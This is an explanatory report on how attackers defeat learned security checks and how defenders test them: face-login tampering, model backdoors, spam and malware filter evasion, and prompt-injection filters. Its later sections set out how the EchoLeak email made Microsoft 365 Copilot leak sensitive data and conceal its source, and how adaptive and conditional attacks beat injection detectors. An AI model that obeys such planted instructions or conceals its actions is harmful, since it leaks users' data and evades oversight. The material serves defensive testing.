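Windows Hello encrypts its stored face records and keeps a hash, a short value computed from the data, to reveal any changes. In July 2025 Insinuator showed why a local administrator, someone with full control over one computer, can get past both measures. The service that reads the records runs under the system's own account, and everything needed to derive its encryption key is on the same computer. An administrator can therefore decrypt the protected part of the database, edit the records and replace the old hash with a new one.

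The researchers demonstrated this with two enrolled people, a local administrator and a user with an account on the company network. Each record links a face to an account identifier. When the researchers swapped the two identifiers, the administrator's face unlocked the other person's account. A later Insinuator post described a more flexible version of the attack, in which the attacker enrols on any Windows computer, extracts his own record and plants it in the victim's laptop.

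An administrator who already controls the laptop can still gain from this attack, because the victim's account may reach servers and files that a local administrator has no right to open. In the business version of Windows Hello, a face match releases a stored secret, which lets the laptop's security chip (the TPM) sign a login request to the company's server. The server receives a valid signature, which contains no information about whose face was matched.

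Keeping the records in the TPM wouldn't solve the problem, because the laptop has to read them before the user has provided any secret, and an administrator could read them the same way. A PIN is different because the user supplies a secret that isn't stored on the computer. According to Insinuator, there is research into deriving a key from the face itself, but Microsoft would have to redesign much of the system to use one. Enhanced Sign-in Security is the practical remedy, since it encrypts the records with keys that only the protected processes can use. The researchers expected Microsoft to rely on it and leave the standard mode unchanged.

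The secret that a match releases needs protection too. In 2024 Dirk-jan Mollema and Ceri Coburn showed that an administrator could decrypt this secret and log in as any enrolled user without touching the face records. Lutra Security's *Windows Hello Tampering Vulnerability* (2026) describes a different flaw, which let someone with an ordinary account tamper with Windows Hello, which stored sensitive information unencrypted. Microsoft published the vulnerability on 11 August 2026 but did not specify whether the information included face records.

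Designers of other systems can have a server sign each record when someone enrols. The signature has to cover the face data and the account name together, because a signature on the face data alone would still be valid if someone moved that data to another account. It should also cover a version number, so that nobody can restore a record the firm has withdrawn. The local administrator must not have access to the signing key or the program that checks the signature.

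### An insider who enrols with a pattern

A signature shows that a record hasn't changed since enrolment, but the person enrolling may have been dishonest. *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) examines an attack in which an insider enrols while wearing a printed pattern on part of the face. Other people wearing the same pattern can then pass as the insider.

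The attack works because face models rely heavily on a few regions. When the team covered the eyes and nose in photos of different people, the models rated the photos as much more alike. Covering the mouth or cheeks had less effect. A pattern over the important regions can hide the features that distinguish people and give every wearer the same ones. The blended photos described in the previous section require pictures of everyone who will use them, and they work less well with more people. This attack requires no pictures of the later intruders, so an insider could sell the pattern to strangers.

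The team made patterns for five insiders and tried each on 500 photos of other people. The attack succeeded every time against the model used to design the patterns. Against five other models, it succeeded between 52% and almost 100% of the time, depending on the model and the photo collections. Without the patterns, at most 1.5% of the faces matched. That maximum is 150 times the false match rate that NIST allows, so some of these models had very lenient thresholds, and stricter ones would probably stop some of the attacks. But the attack also succeeded every time against a model that almost never matched strangers without the patterns.

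Chen and colleagues also tested five commercial face-recognition services and three devices with real cameras. Their highest success rate was 100%, even on devices with liveness detection, but the typical rate may be lower. As with the patterned glasses, a liveness detector would correctly detect a living person.

The best control is to supervise enrolment and require an uncovered face. People in the team's survey said supervision was rare, and some systems let users update their own picture through an app. Where supervision isn't practical, the system can compare the new picture with a trusted older one and send poor matches to a member of staff. A tester can check whether the system requires an uncovered face by trying to enrol with a plain sticker over part of her own. If the system accepts the plain sticker, it may accept a patterned one too.

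### When the reference photo comes from an ID card

Banks and government agencies often enrol people remotely by comparing a selfie with the photo on an identity document. The document supplies the reference data, and a forger can put his own photo beside someone else's name. Even a perfect face matcher would accept him because both pictures show the same person.

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested the stages of this process separately in its Remote Identity Validation Rally.

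| Task | Systems tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Match a selfie to a document photo | 16 | 5 met all the goals |
| Detect forged documents | 7 | 2 met the limit for accepting forgeries |
| Detect fakes shown to the camera, with the user's active participation | 6 | 3 met the limit for accepting fakes |
| Detect fakes shown to the camera, without it | 12 | 1 met the limit for accepting fakes |

Matching was the strongest stage. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports that Paravision's system made 26 false matches in nearly 8 million comparisons, or about one in 300,000, in tests with three phone models and 1,632 volunteers. But the median system wrongly matched pairs of people with similar demographics about 11 times as often as random pairs.

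The document checks were far weaker. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reported that one product wrongly accepted 13.8% of forgeries. Another rejected more than 97% of genuine documents but still accepted over 10% of forgeries. A fraudster facing either product would have a better chance forging a document than attacking the face matcher.

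Reading the chip in a modern passport avoids much of this problem, because the issuing country signs the data on it, including the photo. But a valid signature doesn't rule out that the country accepted a blended photo from the applicant, and many people have only a plastic card without such a chip.

Liveness results also varied widely. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that Paravision's system accepted 1.7% of fakes and was the only one of the 12 in its group to meet the limit. Biometric Update's *Remote Identity Validation Rally enters biometric PAD phase* describes the threats in that round as photographs, displays, masks and similar techniques, so a good result there is not evidence of protection against a virtual camera.

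DHS has since widened the programme. *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs* (Kimery, 2026) reported in September that new tests would cover both threats. A DHS notice carried by Newsroom America announced staggered applications during 2026 and a scheme for sharing deepfake data. Buyers who use the results should check how the testers delivered the deepfakes, because a deepfake shown on a screen in front of the phone tests liveness detection, while the same video sent through a virtual camera tests injection defences.

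### A model edited to confuse two people

Many firms start from a face model that someone else has published. *Facial Misrecognition Systems* (Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir, 2023) shows how an attacker could download such a model, edit its last layer so that two chosen people match, and publish the result as an improved version. The attacker needs some photos of the two people, but no training data or further training. Neither person has to wear anything or alter a photo.

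The model turns a face into a list of numbers, which can be treated as a position in space. The edit removes the one direction in which the two people's average positions differ, so both averages end up at the same point. Similarly, two lamps that are far apart appear in the same place to someone looking along the line that joins them.

Flattening the view of a real room like this would make many other objects overlap, but a face model may use 512 dimensions, so losing one hardly affects anyone else. Removing one direction multiplies 1 − s by about d/(d − 1) on average, where s is the similarity of two unrelated lists and d is the number of dimensions. With 512 dimensions, a score of 0.82 would fall to about 0.8196.

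The team merged the actors Morgan Freeman and Scarlett Johansson in this way, and the edited model matched photos of one to photos of the other 98.47% of the time. In most of the experiments, accuracy on other people fell by less than 0.05%. A related edit hid a chosen person by preventing the model from matching two photos of them. It worked at least 97% of the time for each of ten celebrities. Someone on a watchlist could use such an edit to avoid being recognized. Several edits could also coexist in one model, even if the attackers didn't know about each other.

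An ordinary accuracy test is very unlikely to reveal the merger. In a test set of 1,000 people, about 50 pairs would already match by mistake at an FMR of 1 in 10,000. The edit adds one more mistaken match, and only if both of the chosen people are in the set. The firm could compare all its employees with each other, but that wouldn't help if one of the chosen people is an outsider. Many backdoor detectors also look for a special pattern that triggers the error, and this edit doesn't use one.

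Zehavi and colleagues found that the basic edit can be detected because the last layer's table of weights loses a dimension. They then designed a version that avoids this loss, so a model that passes a test for it may still have been edited.

Controlling where the model comes from is therefore safer. A firm can get the file from the original publisher, check the publisher's signature and do any fine-tuning itself. Whenever the program loads the file, it should check it against a hash that someone who can replace the model can't also replace. None of this would expose a dishonest publisher, or an employee who edited the weights before the publisher signed them. For a high-value system, the firm could run a second model from an unrelated source on the same pictures and investigate large disagreements, since an edit to one model would not affect the other.

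Signing the model may not protect a face check that runs on the attacker's own phone. If a bank's app runs the check there and reports only "passed" to the server, the attacker can forge that report without changing the model. The bank can prevent this by running the check on its own server, which forces the attacker to forge the video instead.

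## Testing filters for email, files and AI prompts

An attacker writes the email that a filter receives, so he can control the filter's input without bypassing a camera. He has the same control over a file he uploads or a prompt he types.

Later parts of a system often skip their own checks on whatever a content filter labels harmless, so the filter can affect access even though it doesn't grant any rights itself. The mail program shows the message without a warning, the computer runs the file with the user's rights, and the language model processes the prompt alongside any data it can reach. The accounting firm therefore has to test its spam filter as part of the access control for its clients' records.

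### Why the attacker has the advantage

A login system can limit the number of tries at a face check because every try goes through it. The owner of a filter often can't, because an attacker can buy the same product, test messages in private and send only one that passes. The owner never receives the messages that failed. If the filter catches 99% of independently written variants, an attacker who tests 300 has a 95% chance of finding at least one that gets through.

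An attacker can use what he observes about a filter to work out how to get past it. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues, 2021) sorts attacks by how much the attacker can observe. An attacker who has the model can calculate which changes will help most. One who sees only its score can make a change and check whether the score moved. One who sees only the verdict learns less from each try but can still search for a version that works.

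Attackers have less freedom to alter malware than to alter a picture, because one wrong byte can crash a program, while a picture with changed pixels is still a picture. They also can't slightly change a command, such as the one that writes a file, the way they can slightly change a pixel's colour. But they can leave the working parts alone and add material that the program never uses. Text is even more flexible, because they can change the wording, language and tone of a request and still ask for the same thing.

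### Leaked scores at Proofpoint

NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020) describes a flaw in Proofpoint Email Protection, a commercial email filter. The product wrote spam scores into each message's header, the technical details that mail programs normally hide. According to Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020), some customers' servers accepted mail for addresses that didn't exist, then bounced it to the sender with the scores attached. An outsider who collected enough scores could train a model to imitate the filter, then use the copy to learn which emails scored well.

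Proofpoint disputed the flaw's importance. The copied engine detected only spam, not malware, and the leaked number was an intermediate score that the product didn't use directly to block messages. Most customers also had a newer engine that updated its scoring in real time and separately for each recipient. Proofpoint rated the flaw's severity at 3.7 out of 10. It advised customers to reject mail for unknown addresses at the outset, which prevents the bounces, and said they could also remove the scores from the headers.

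These points are fair, since a copy goes out of date when the original changes, but they don't help a customer who relied only on the older engine. Neither NIST nor Proofpoint reports how many crafted emails got past a live filter. The case is therefore stronger evidence that outsiders can copy a filter than that the copy helped them much. A reviewer can check for the same leak by emailing a test address and a made-up one, then reading the headers of any messages that come back.

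NIST filed the flaw under "Incorrect Comparison", one of the two broader categories that contain CWE-1039. This is another attack on a learned check that the count in the first section does not include.

### Harmless text at Cylance

In July 2019 the security company Skylight Cyber showed that text copied from a video game could make the antivirus product CylancePROTECT accept malware. The product used a neural network to score programs from −1,000 (most malicious) to 1,000 (most harmless). Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes a password-stealing tool that scored −852. With text from the game attached, the tool scored 999 and still ran.

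The trick worked on all ten programs on a list of top malware for May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives the reported success rate as about 85% and Cylance's own figure as 50%. It says an attacker would need little effort in either case.

The weighted sum from the first section shows how this can happen. Suppose a program's malicious features contribute −9 to its score and its harmless features contribute 1, for a total of −8. Adding harmless material worth 17 raises the total to 9, although every malicious feature is still there. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) builds on monotonic models, which can rule out this kind of error because adding features never makes a file look safer.

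Skylight Cyber chose the game because it was on Cylance's short list of exceptions for certain families of programs. Skylight Cyber guessed that Cylance had added the exceptions to correct mistakes, and that later training had biased the model in favour of anything resembling those programs. If so, an attempt to reduce false alarms helped to create the weakness. A reviewer should ask which exceptions a filter has and include them in the test.

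BlackBerry (2019), Cylance's owner, replied that the bypass was not universal because it affected one component in certain circumstances. That is correct, but an attacker rarely needs a method that works every time. BlackBerry added checks for tampering, changed the model to detect when a few features had too much influence, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The CERT Coordination Center expected these changes to stop the published attack but thought the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering". In September, Skylight Cyber reported that the home edition was still vulnerable and that it could not verify the fix in the business edition.

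### What later malware tests found

Attack programs can now make such changes automatically. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) ran five of these programs on two large malware collections to get the files past EMBER, a research classifier from 2018. Of the files EMBER had originally caught, 98% in one collection and 92% in the other got past it once altered.

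EMBER was an easy target, though, because it caught only 42% of the files in the first collection even before anyone altered them. A newer classifier, released with the benchmark *EMBER2024* (2025), caught 98% of the same unaltered files, and the attack programs were much less successful against it. The benchmark also includes 6,315 malicious files that every antivirus product on the scanning service VirusTotal missed at first. According to Košťál and Jureček, the new classifier catches about 94% of malware in the ordinary test but does substantially worse on these initially missed files, so a buyer should ask for both results.

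Košťál and Jureček also submitted their altered files to VirusTotal, which scanned them with about 70 commercial products. Some products missed many of the files, but most of the ten leading products did well. This is good evidence that a well-maintained filter can resist attacks built for a different one. The products may be better than these results suggest, because the team didn't check whether the altered malware still worked, and the versions on VirusTotal may lack protections that paying customers get.

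The test is much weaker evidence about attacks built for those products. One attack program beat EMBER 54% of the time and commercial products only about 2% of the time, according to its developers. But another, MalwareTotal, had success rates of 93% and 99% against two commercial products, its developers reported.

Antivirus products usually combine several detection methods. Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) built such a system in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* to see how the combination fails. It first checked each file for signatures, which are fixed patterns from known malware. One model then examined the file without running it, and another judged its behaviour in an emulator. The team attacked the system with altered versions of 700 malware files. Signatures stopped about 75% of the attacks when the attacker ignored them, but only about 25% when the attacker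 avoided adding anything that would trigger them.

The team also tried a faster version that skipped the behaviour test whenever the first model was confident that a file was harmless. It caught about 96% of ordinary malware with a false-alarm rate of about 1%. Under attack, however, malware could often get through by fooling only the first model. The second model, trained on only 3,373 reports instead of 67,611, stopped almost none of the attacks that reached it. The slower version was the most robust overall, but it took at least four seconds per file on average.

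Attacks also slowed the system, because the altered files were larger and more of them reached the emulator. The accounting firm's email filter lets mail through when it runs out of time, so the firm should test it with large messages and messages that take a long time to scan.

Some filters keep learning from the material they receive. *REPLICANT* (2026) reports that retraining on altered malware is one of the few defences with consistent experimental support. This defence depends on correct labels. In one experiment by Košťál and Jureček, altered malware wrongly labelled as harmless made up 0.5% of the training data. After retraining, the share of attacks that got through rose from 26% to 93%. A reviewer should find out who can influence the labels, such as users who can mark messages as "not spam".

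### Filters that look for prompt injection

Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stretch of text. A prompt-injection filter scans the material for hostile instructions before the model reads it. The filter is often a smaller language model trained on ordinary text and known attacks. Microsoft (2025) describes its filter, Prompt Shields, as a classifier trained on known techniques in several languages and updated as new ones appear.

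Filtering AI prompts is harder than detecting malware in one respect. An analyst can run a suspicious program and see whether it steals passwords, but the same sentence can be harmless or harmful depending on who acts on it. When a client emails to ask for a copy of last year's tax return, an accountant can check who is asking and decide whether to send it. If an AI assistant treats the request as an order, anyone who imitates the client's email may receive the return. A filter strict enough to catch every such request would also block much of the firm's ordinary mail.

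### Twelve defences against adaptive attacks

Developers often test these defences on a fixed collection of old attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues instead designed attacks for 12 published defences. Some were meant to stop prompt injection and others jailbreaks. The defences included special instructions to the model, extra training, separate filters and tests based on a secret.

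The team tested 12 defences using four methods. It calculated useful changes from the model's internals, trained a language model to write better attacks, and repeatedly revised the most promising texts. The fourth method was a competition in which more than 500 people tried to beat the defences for $20,000 in prizes. Against most of the defences, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, although the developers of most had reported rates near zero.

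Four of the defences were filters. The team tested them with AgentDojo, a simulated workplace in which an assistant uses tools such as email and calendars. The attack program had up to 800 tries at each of 80 combinations of an ordinary task and a malicious one, and it received the filter's confidence score after every try. The table gives the results with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the assistant.

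| Filter | Success of an old, fixed attack | Success of the adaptive attack | Median tries until it worked | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |

PIGuard did best, stopping the old attack completely and making the adaptive one fail in 29% of cases, but the assistant completed only about half as many ordinary tasks as it did without a filter. PromptGuard barely affected ordinary work or the attacks. With either PromptGuard or Google's Model Armor, nearly as many of the old attacks got through as with no filter, so a buyer can't assume that a filter will stop even published attacks.

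The attack's success also depended on the assistant. With OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, the adaptive attack succeeded in 75% of cases without a filter and in 49% with PIGuard. Newer models have since replaced both assistants and may do better. Nasr and colleagues also found that combining several filters did not stop their attacks.

A success rate of 90% means that the attacker eventually found a message that worked in 90% of the cases, not that 90% of hostile messages get through. In the human competition, most individual messages failed. Against one setup with PromptGuard and GPT-5 Mini, 1.3% of submissions succeeded. If tries were independent, that rate would still give an attacker a 73% chance of at least one success in 100 tries.

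These attackers had unusual resources, including the filters' scores, and a criminal attacking a hosted product may see much less. The team assumed a strong attacker because it wanted to know whether the defences worked, not how much effort it took to break them. The human competitors had less information, yet at least one of them succeeded in each of the 29 cases where the team compared the two methods, while the program succeeded in 69%.

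### Why known-answer detection fails

Known-answer detection is a prompt-injection filter that uses a language model's tendency to follow stray instructions. It gives a separate model a secret word, tells it to repeat the word and ignore everything else, then adds the incoming text. If the model repeats the word, the filter labels the text clean. If it doesn't, it has probably followed an instruction hidden in the text, so the filter blocks the text. DataSentinel strengthens this test by training the model to be especially easy to distract, and reports almost perfect detection.

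*How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues, 2025) showed that the idea has a basic flaw. The filter gives a testing model the incoming text along with a test instruction, and passes the text if the model returns a secret word. The main model then receives the same text with the user's real task instead of the test instruction. A text can pass the test and still make the main model carry out an attacker's request, because it can contain an instruction that applies only when the test instruction is absent.

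Keeping the word k secret doesn't help, because the testing model has to read the word to repeat it, and the attacker's text can tell it to do so. Making the model easier to distract weakens the test further, because the model also becomes more likely to follow the attacker's conditional instruction. Choudhary and colleagues reduced the detection rate to as little as 1.5% and got the main model to carry out the malicious task up to 88% of the time. They did this without access to either model's internals and without an automated search.

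Nasr and colleagues found the same problem in MELON, a defence that runs the assistant a second time with a different task and compares its actions in the two runs. With Llama 3.3 as the assistant, their program beat MELON 76% of the time without information about how MELON worked and 95% of the time with it. Any test of behaviour is unreliable if the material being tested can distinguish the test from real use. Malware, for example, can detect that it is in an emulator and run harmlessly until it is outside.

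### EchoLeak

In January 2025 researchers at Aim Labs found that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak private data. Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails, files and chats. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the finders' account of the attack.

The attack began with an email from outside the company. Microsoft's classifier was supposed to keep prompt injections away from Copilot, but it let this one through because the instructions were worded as if they were meant for the employee. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents. It then followed the email's instructions to put the most sensitive information it had into a web address in its answer and not to mention the email.

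Two more controls should have stopped the data from leaving. Copilot removed external links from its answers, but the rule missed one way of writing them. The researchers made the link point to an image, so the browser would load it without a click. The browser accepted images only from approved sites, but one approved site was a Microsoft Teams service that fetched content from other addresses on request. Its request to the attacker's server carried the data.

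The attack could expose anything in Copilot's context at the time, including the chat history, retrieved documents, and the names of the user and the organisation. According to the timeline in *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Microsoft completed the fix on its own servers in May 2025, and the details became public on 11 June. Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers had been affected.

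EchoLeak relied on a classifier's mistake and on gaps in two fixed rules, the link rule and the list of approved sites. Microsoft could find and close those gaps, but no one can list every email that the classifier would misread. Ravia thinks such classifiers need far more realistic training examples than exist. The company behind the research sells its own protection for AI systems, so it had a reason to stress the weakness of Microsoft's, but the working attack supports the point.

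### What a filter is still good for

Microsoft says its approach "does not rely on our ability to block all prompt injections". It tells designers to expect some attacks to succeed, and it combines filters with limits outside the model on what a successful attack can do. In this design, the filters' job is to stop common attacks using few resources and to make other attacks take more effort.

In tests by Nasr and colleagues, PIGuard raised the median number of tries an attacker needed from 13 to 46. If every try has to be a real email to the accounting firm, 46 strange messages may attract attention. If the attacker can subscribe to the same assistant and filter, he can make those tries cheaply on his own account. A filter therefore protects better when outsiders can't get a copy or see its scores.

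A useful test starts with known attacks, because they are easy to run and may show that the filter is misconfigured. Testers should then learn how the filter works and revise their messages each time it blocks one, using test accounts, invented client records and a harmless target action. Nasr and colleagues recommend using people as well as attack programs. Testers should record both the share of messages that get through and the number of tries before the first success, since a filter can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

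She also has to run ordinary mail through the filter at the same threshold and count how many of the assistant's normal tasks still work. Someone should check by hand the attacks that were scored as successful. In one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments, the attack program exploited a fault in the scoring and got high scores just by repeating a phrase many times, so those scores weren't evidence about the defence.

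Some AI agents also use a classifier to decide whether a proposed action can go ahead without a person's approval. A reviewer should ask for the developer's published miss rate, because by the time anyone notices a miss, the agent has already acted.

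## Making the model harder to fool

When a test finds a weakness, the supplier usually responds by improving the model. In CWE-1039, MITRE suggests adversarial training, pruning, hardening, having several models vote, abstaining when unsure, cleaning the input, defensive distillation and returning less detailed scores. MITRE doesn't rank these methods, although some work much better than others and researchers broke defensive distillation in 2016.

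### Adversarial training

Adversarial training adds adversarial examples, with their correct labels, to the training data. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, expressed it as a minimum-maximum problem:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is a training picture, y is its correct label and θ are the model's weights. S is the set of changes the attacker may make, δ is one of those changes, L measures how wrong the model's answer is, and E is the average over the training data. The inner part is the attack, which searches for the permitted change that makes the model most wrong. The outer part is the training, which searches for the weights that minimize the average of those worst errors.

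Nobody can solve either part exactly for a large network. In practice, the training program shifts every value in a picture slightly in the direction that increases the error, pulls back any value that has moved too far, and repeats this several times. Then it adjusts the weights using the altered picture. With ten steps per picture, training takes about eleven times as much computation as usual. Mądry and colleagues found that the network also has to be much larger than one that only handles ordinary pictures.

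RobustBench, a public leaderboard, measures robust accuracy, which is the share of pictures that a model still labels correctly under attack. It uses AutoAttack, a standard set of four automated attacks. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, the attacks may change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. An undefended network on RobustBench labels 94.78% of the unaltered pictures correctly and none of the attacked ones. The 2017 network correctly labels 87.14% of the unaltered pictures and 44.04% of the attacked ones, and the best network listed in April 2026 scores 93.68% and 73.71%.

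The loss of accuracy looks larger in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares robust models with the best ordinary models. The table combines those figures with RobustBench scores.

| Pictures | Largest change per value | Best ordinary model, unaltered pictures | Leading robust model, unaltered pictures | Leading robust model, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | 8 levels | 99.50% | 93.68% | 73.71% |
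| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 8 levels | 96.08% | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet (1,000 categories) | 4 levels | 91.00% | 78.80% | 62.12% |

On CIFAR-10, errors on harmless pictures rise from 0.5% to 6.3%. Part of the gap comes from comparing models of different designs. Across 98 robust CIFAR-10 models, Bunzel found an average accuracy loss of 12.0 points against the best ordinary model, but 7.6 points against ordinary models of the same or a similar design.

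These models label objects rather than compare faces. Any wrong label counts as a successful attack, whereas someone trying to log in as the owner needs one particular answer. Even so, the attacks turn about a fifth of the best CIFAR-10 model's correct answers into wrong ones, which is far too many for a model used as the only check.

The training also protects mainly against the changes in S. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites a test of 16 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths, in which accuracy against the worst attack fell below that of random guessing. A supplier who advertises adversarial training should therefore specify which changes it covered.

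The strength of the training attack matters for text too. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), a study that included spam classifiers, training against a weak attack never brought a stronger attack's success rate down to the 10% target at any model size. Larger models learned from fewer examples, but each round of training took more compute. *Comprehensive Survey on Adversarial Examples in Cybersecurity* (Li, 2024) describes a malware experiment in which adversarial training reduced the share of altered files that got through only from 73% to 67%.

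### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation trains one network normally, then trains a second on the first one's probabilities instead of plain labels. During training, both networks divide their final scores by a number called the temperature, often 100, before turning them into probabilities. The second network compensates by learning to produce scores about 100 times larger. Its scores are no longer divided once it is in use, so its probabilities are extremely close to 0 or 1. Small changes to a picture then barely affect these probabilities, so an attack can't use them to work out which changes would fool the network.

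In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) undid this by dividing the scores by the temperature again and making a few other small changes to an existing attack. The original attack had succeeded 0.45% of the time against a distilled network. The modified one succeeded on 96.4% of pictures, changing an average of 4.7% of the pixels. It succeeded on 86% with an ordinary network, though they had tuned it for the distilled one. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), they reported three further attacks that succeeded every time on both kinds of network.

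An attacker may not even need to know that a face check uses distillation. According to the survey *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (2020), adversarial examples made on undistilled networks transfer well to distilled ones. MITRE's mitigations, revised in April 2025, almost nine years after the first of these attacks, still include distillation. MITRE also describes distillation as something to apply before data reaches the model, although it is a way of training the model. A reviewer should not give a supplier credit for using distillation.

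### Pruning and hardening

Pruning removes the weights that matter least, which makes a network smaller and faster. MITRE writes that pruning "has shown resilience to adversarial perturbed data", but the evidence on RobustBench suggests that it isn't a defence in itself. It preserves most of the robustness a network gains from adversarial training and doesn't add any. HYDRA, a pruned and adversarially trained network, has a robust accuracy of 57.14%, compared with 59.53% for an unpruned network of the same design. That is a small loss if the model has to fit on a phone.

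Hardening a model means making its output less sensitive to small changes in the input, often by penalizing that sensitivity during training. Results vary widely, with three such methods on the leaderboard having robust accuracies of 38.50%, 1.35% and 0.26%. A brochure that describes a model as "hardened" is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless it includes a test result.

A stricter method builds the network so that moving the input by some distance changes the score by at most K times that distance. An input that scores m below the threshold then needs a change of at least m/K to pass. In the laptop example, the colleague scored 0.16 and the threshold was 0.70, so with K = 1 the change would have to be at least 0.54. For ordinary networks, the limits on K are so loose that this guarantee is almost worthless. Most networks built for the purpose had no more than 32 million weights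 until *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled the method to between one and two billion.

### A proof for small changes

Randomized smoothing can guarantee, for almost any model, that small changes to the input won't alter the answer. The system makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to every value in each copy, runs the model on all of them and returns the most common answer. The noise is much larger than a typical adversarial change and masks it. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) calculated the size of change below which the answer is guaranteed to stay the same.

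Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and p the probability that the model gives the winning answer on a noisy copy. When there are two possible answers, such as match and no match, the guaranteed radius is

R = σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. To compare a change with R, one squares the change to each value, adds the squares and takes the square root.

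The formula comes from a worst case. Changing the input by a distance r shifts all its noisy copies by r. Cohen and colleagues proved that the winning answer loses the most votes when the boundary between the answers is flat and perpendicular to the shift. Its share then falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which stays above one half as long as r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

Suppose σ is 0.25, on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1, and p is 0.99. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, so the radius R is about 0.58. A colour picture of 112 by 112 pixels has 37,632 values. If the attacker spreads the change evenly, each value can move by 0.58/√37,632, or about 0.003, which is less than one brightness level out of 255. The radius also covers a change of 148 levels to a single value.

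The system has to estimate p by sampling, which takes time. Even if the network gives the same answer for every noisy copy, the system needs 688 copies to establish that p is at least 0.99 with a 0.1% risk of error. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies, which took 110 seconds per ImageNet picture. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025), Sun, Mao and Vechev report that 10,000 copies took about 14 seconds on a newer graphics card. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a nearly tenfold speed-up from treating the network as linear around each input, so a buyer should ask whether its guarantee holds for the real network. A login system can also skip the proof and use only the vote, which took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies in the 2019 experiments.

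Noise also reduces accuracy. When Sun and colleagues raised σ from 0.25 to 1.0 on CIFAR-10, a standard smoothed model's accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 86.61% to 47.98%. The technique has improved, though. The best ImageNet model for a radius of 0.5 in 2019 labelled 67% of unaltered pictures correctly, and 49% both correctly and with a proof. A newer system that removes the noise before classifying raises these figures to 74.4% and 64.4%.

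### Masks and recordings are outside the proof

Suppose a pair of patterned glasses covers 6% of the 112 by 112 picture and changes each value there by 0.3. The total change is about 14, or 25 times the guaranteed radius. A mask covers more of the face, so it changes the picture more. The proof gives no protection against these attacks, though they may still fail.

A recording of the owner is a more basic problem for the guarantee, which covers only small changes to whatever picture the system receives. The recording already shows the right face, so the matcher correctly recognises it, and the proof adds only that slight changes to the picture won't change that result. Even a face check that accepted everybody would earn a perfect certificate for every face, because its answer would never change. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues,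 2025) makes the general point that attacked inputs can receive certificates too.

The guarantee also depends on what the attacker can change. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) applies smoothing to a filter that compares uploaded pictures with known ones, and its proof assumes that the attacker can change only the upload. The equivalent proof for a face login would not hold if someone replaced the enrolment record. *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition* (2022) extends smoothing to meaningful changes in a face, but only along directions that the designer defines in advance, and an attacker can choose others.

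Cullen and colleagues add that certificates can help attackers by showing where adversarial examples can't be, which narrows the search. They consider a missing certificate the only reliable signal for a defender. The system should keep certificates private, and it could send a login without one to the fallback route.

### Cleaning the input

Cleaning changes the input before it reaches the model, for example by compressing a picture or removing noise. This can spoil an attack whose designer didn't expect it, but an attacker who knows about the cleaning can look for a manipulation that survives it.

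First results can be misleading, as RobustBench shows. MeanSparse, a related method that suppresses small variations inside the network, appeared to raise the leading CIFAR-10 model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%. An attack that accounted for the suppression step then reduced it to 73.10%, below the original figure. On another model, robust accuracy appeared to rise from 71.07% to 72.08% but then fell to 68.94%, again below the original.

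Cleaning is better justified in a content filter when it removes something the recipient doesn't need. Cylance's antivirus model accepted malware with harmless text attached, and a program that strips unused data from files removes one place to put such text. The recipient must get the same cleaned version that the filter checks, or an attacker can hide material in the parts removed before the check. Some legitimate files will lose features their senders wanted.

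### When several models help

Suppose a fake gets past each of two models 10% of the time, and the system requires both to accept. If their errors are independent, 1% of fakes get through. If 80% of the fakes that fool one model also fool the other, 8% get through, only slightly fewer than with one model. The share that gets through is the first model's error rate multiplied by the second model's error rate on the fakes that fooled the first. A reviewer can measure the second rate by keeping every fake that fools the first model and trying it on the second.

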